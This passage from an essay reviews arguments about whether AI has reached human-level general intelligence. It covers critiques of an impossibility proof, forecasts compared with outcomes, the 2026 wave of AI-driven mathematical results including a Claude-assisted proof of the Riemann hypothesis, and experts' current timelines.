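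1. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that another problem is intractable. Someone can draw examples (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and knows that either a short, fast program predicts y perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to say which.
2. Suppose that a fast learning method could always solve the engineer's problem.
3. Run this method on the examples from Hirahara's problem several times, and test the programs it finds on new examples.
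4. If one of them clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If none does, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so there is no such learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the third step. D is human behaviour in the description of the engineer's task, but in the proof it can be anything that a fast program can generate. A method might learn human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's examples, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method can learn every distribution that a fast program can generate, which computer scientists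 already knew.

Guerzhoy notes that the proof would work just as well if "human behaviour" were replaced throughout with "the labels in ImageNet", even though networks have learned those labels. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell light pictures from dark ones. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues with true and random labels also illustrate that what a method can learn depends on the structure of the data.

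No practical learner can learn certain distributions. Cryptographers, for example, design functions whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Human behaviour is much more orderly, since people mostly follow grammar when they talk and the rules when they play chess. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that an important part of it resembles a cipher. People can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, but predicting the result without the key is not an interesting test of a machine.

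The easy target also counts against the conclusion, because language models give humanlike replies far more often than random choice would, even late in a long conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in trivially simple situations, but a long conversation is not trivially simple.

None of this proves that human behaviour *is* learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. He adds in his 2026 paper that if physical processes produced people, and producing them is intractable, then our existence is an astronomically unlikely accident, unless a widely held but unproved assumption about hard problems (P ≠ NP) is false. This is a good reason to doubt that every way of producing minds is intractable. It is weaker support for the claim that minds can be learned from recorded behaviour, because evolution didn't produce them that way.

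Even if the proof is correct, it is about imitating people, because under the engineer's test a machine's answers would count as errors if they were better than any person's.

### The claim that it has already happened

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Like Turing, they think we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they say and do. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that language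 models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third.

They also argue that several supposed requirements for intelligence are unnecessary. Current models don't set their own goals, but an oracle that only answers questions wouldn't either, and we would still call it intelligent. Stephen Hawking could hardly move, but this did not make him less intelligent.

Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses physical tasks as an anthropocentric demand. Tim Maudlin argued that the same behaviour is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine built to reproduce what people write. In a grocery, he said, a glance is enough to tell you that something is an apple, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to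 make imitation apples. This is a fair point about evidence. But Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the universe, which assumes his conclusion that language models are unintelligent.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, which benchmarks don't measure. In one experiment, models and people judged how trustworthy news sources were. They often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. Such unwarranted confidence matters by any standard. The experiment also found that the models used different criteria from people, but this matters only if a match requires the same process,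 which Chen and colleagues never claimed.

*Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question itself is flawed, because if intelligence is a mix of related abilities, the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues had a good case that the models equalled human output on a very wide range of written tasks, but much less evidence that they could take on unfamiliar work and learn it as they went along, as people do.

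### Forecasts and what happened

Herbert Simon's forecast about chess came true thirty years late, and Dreyfus expected the difficulties to be permanent. Some recent forecasts have also been too optimistic, and others too pessimistic.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022 (made in 2021) | About 13% | About 50% |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (made in 2022) | 2.3% chance from superforecasters, 8.6% from AI experts | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
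| Another Millennium Prize problem solved by the end of 2026 (made in 2026) | 10% chance from superforecasters | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
| Deep learning outperforms radiologists (made in 2016) | Within 5 years, perhaps 10 | Hospitals still employed radiologists in large numbers in 2025 |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis (made in 2019) | 2020 | A small service began in June 2025 |

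MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school competitions. In August 2021, when the best model solved about 7 per cent of them, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley commissioned professional forecasters to predict future scores. They expected about 50 per cent in 2025, but Google's Minerva reached that in 2022. Steinhardt and the benchmark's other creators had calculated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> weights to reach even 40 per cent. Minerva had 540 billion, or 5.4 × 10<sup>11</sup>. The calculation had not allowed for better methods, such as those Google used when it trained Minerva further on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers.

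The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The median date for a gold medal was 2035 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, and 2030 among experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025. The institute also collected the 10 per cent forecast for another Millennium problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

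Geoffrey Hinton made the forecast about radiologists, saying that people should stop training them. Programs became good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues, decide which scans to do, and take responsibility for the result. The Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton later said that he had meant only the analysis of images and had been wrong about the timing. Elon Musk made the forecast about robotaxis, and Tesla's first robotaxis still carried a safety monitor.

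Five forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, but in these, people seem to have underestimated progress on problems whose answers anyone can check, and overestimated how soon success at a task would let a machine do the whole job.

### The mathematics of 2026

Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that an Olympiad gold medal was a good baseline for what AI could do in mathematics. Olympiad problems are hard, but someone has already solved them. According to Understanding AI, May was the first time a language model resolved a fairly famous open problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more advances and estimated their total cost at about 2,000 dollars at its public prices, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium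 Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

OpenAI then released hundreds of results on 6 October. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) counts 722 papers containing at least 372 full or partial proofs, about 300 of them formally verified. It reports that each proof took three hours of computing. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, said that every major open problem he had mentioned in public was solved overnight.

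The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is about a function that begins as a simple sum,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 he conjectured that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all the function's zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

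On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and that independent checking programs confirmed the proof the next day. Alpöge had directed the project towards a promising approach. Claude then made advances that relied on some mathematics he had not mastered, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof has since shrunk to 300,000 lines or fewer.

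The proof also answers an argument LeCun had made since 2023, that small errors accumulate, so long chains of output are bound to go wrong. If each line had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of 17 million correct lines would be about 1 in 10<sup>738</sup>, but a system that can check its work and repair its mistakes doesn't need to get every line right the first time.

An analysis by djbinder on LessWrong (December 2026), "Quantifying the mathocalypse", ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) estimated that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, the expected number out of 100 resolved in six months is

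100 × (1 − 2<sup>−0.5/100</sup>) ≈ 0.35

The two lists of problems differ, so the comparison is rough, but 32 is about ninety times as many.

### Does it only recombine?

Before most of these results, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed AI's early successes on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they said that such proofs mainly showed an ability to search and recombine existing techniques quickly, and that some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This counts against another common suspicion, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be done by trying enough cases.

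The Riemann hypothesis was not obscure. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prized such problems because they were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between separate areas. How far he was right depends on the ideas in the proof. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, who found that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together before. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis used completely different ideas.

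Even if the system only recombined what it had learned, that was enough to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, so being limited to recombination would not keep machines below human level. Human mathematicians also build on techniques they have learned.

A better answer from sceptics is that mathematics is unusually suited to machines, because a computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and discard its failures. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This possibility deserves to be taken seriously, because the strongest models of late 2026 still occasionally miscounted steaming mugs in a picture.

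They can also point out that Riemann asked the question and Alpöge chose the approach. Choosing worthwhile questions is a large part of research, and proving a conjecture that people had already stated is little evidence that a system can do that. But Alpöge's account makes it hard to treat Claude as a mere assistant.

Other mathematicians value the understanding a proof can bring. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding as well as theorems. The Fields medallist James Maynard was excited by the Riemann proof but found it slightly unsatisfying, because no human yet fully understood it. This is a good reason to keep studying the proof, but it doesn't show that Claude lacked understanding when producing it, since people's difficulty in following an argument doesn't show how well its author understands it.

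### What people expect now

Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. He uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, so it need not equal the best scientists. His view has hardly changed since 2011, when he gave 2028 as his average estimate for human-level AI, mainly because he expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially.

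His DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal (October 2026). Hassabis uses a more demanding standard, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would test whether the system can form new concepts itself, the ability that sceptics find missing from the mathematical results.

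In 2025, Patel thought that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back for years. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics. His forecast depends on whether AI research is similar enough to mathematics. Progress can be measured in AI research too, since developers can check whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but an experiment on a large model takes far longer than checking a proof.

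In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil had argued in 2025 that AI researchers need both good ideas and computing power for experiments, so a shortage of chips would soon limit what a large number of automated researchers could do. He also expected skills such as carrying out long projects to need much more computing power than models had used so far.

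Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that this will determine how quickly AI affects the world. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. The history of radiology supports their view that jobs change slowly. It offers less evidence that the chasm will persist, because developers might find better ways to judge open-ended work. The forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH had similarly failed to allow for new methods.
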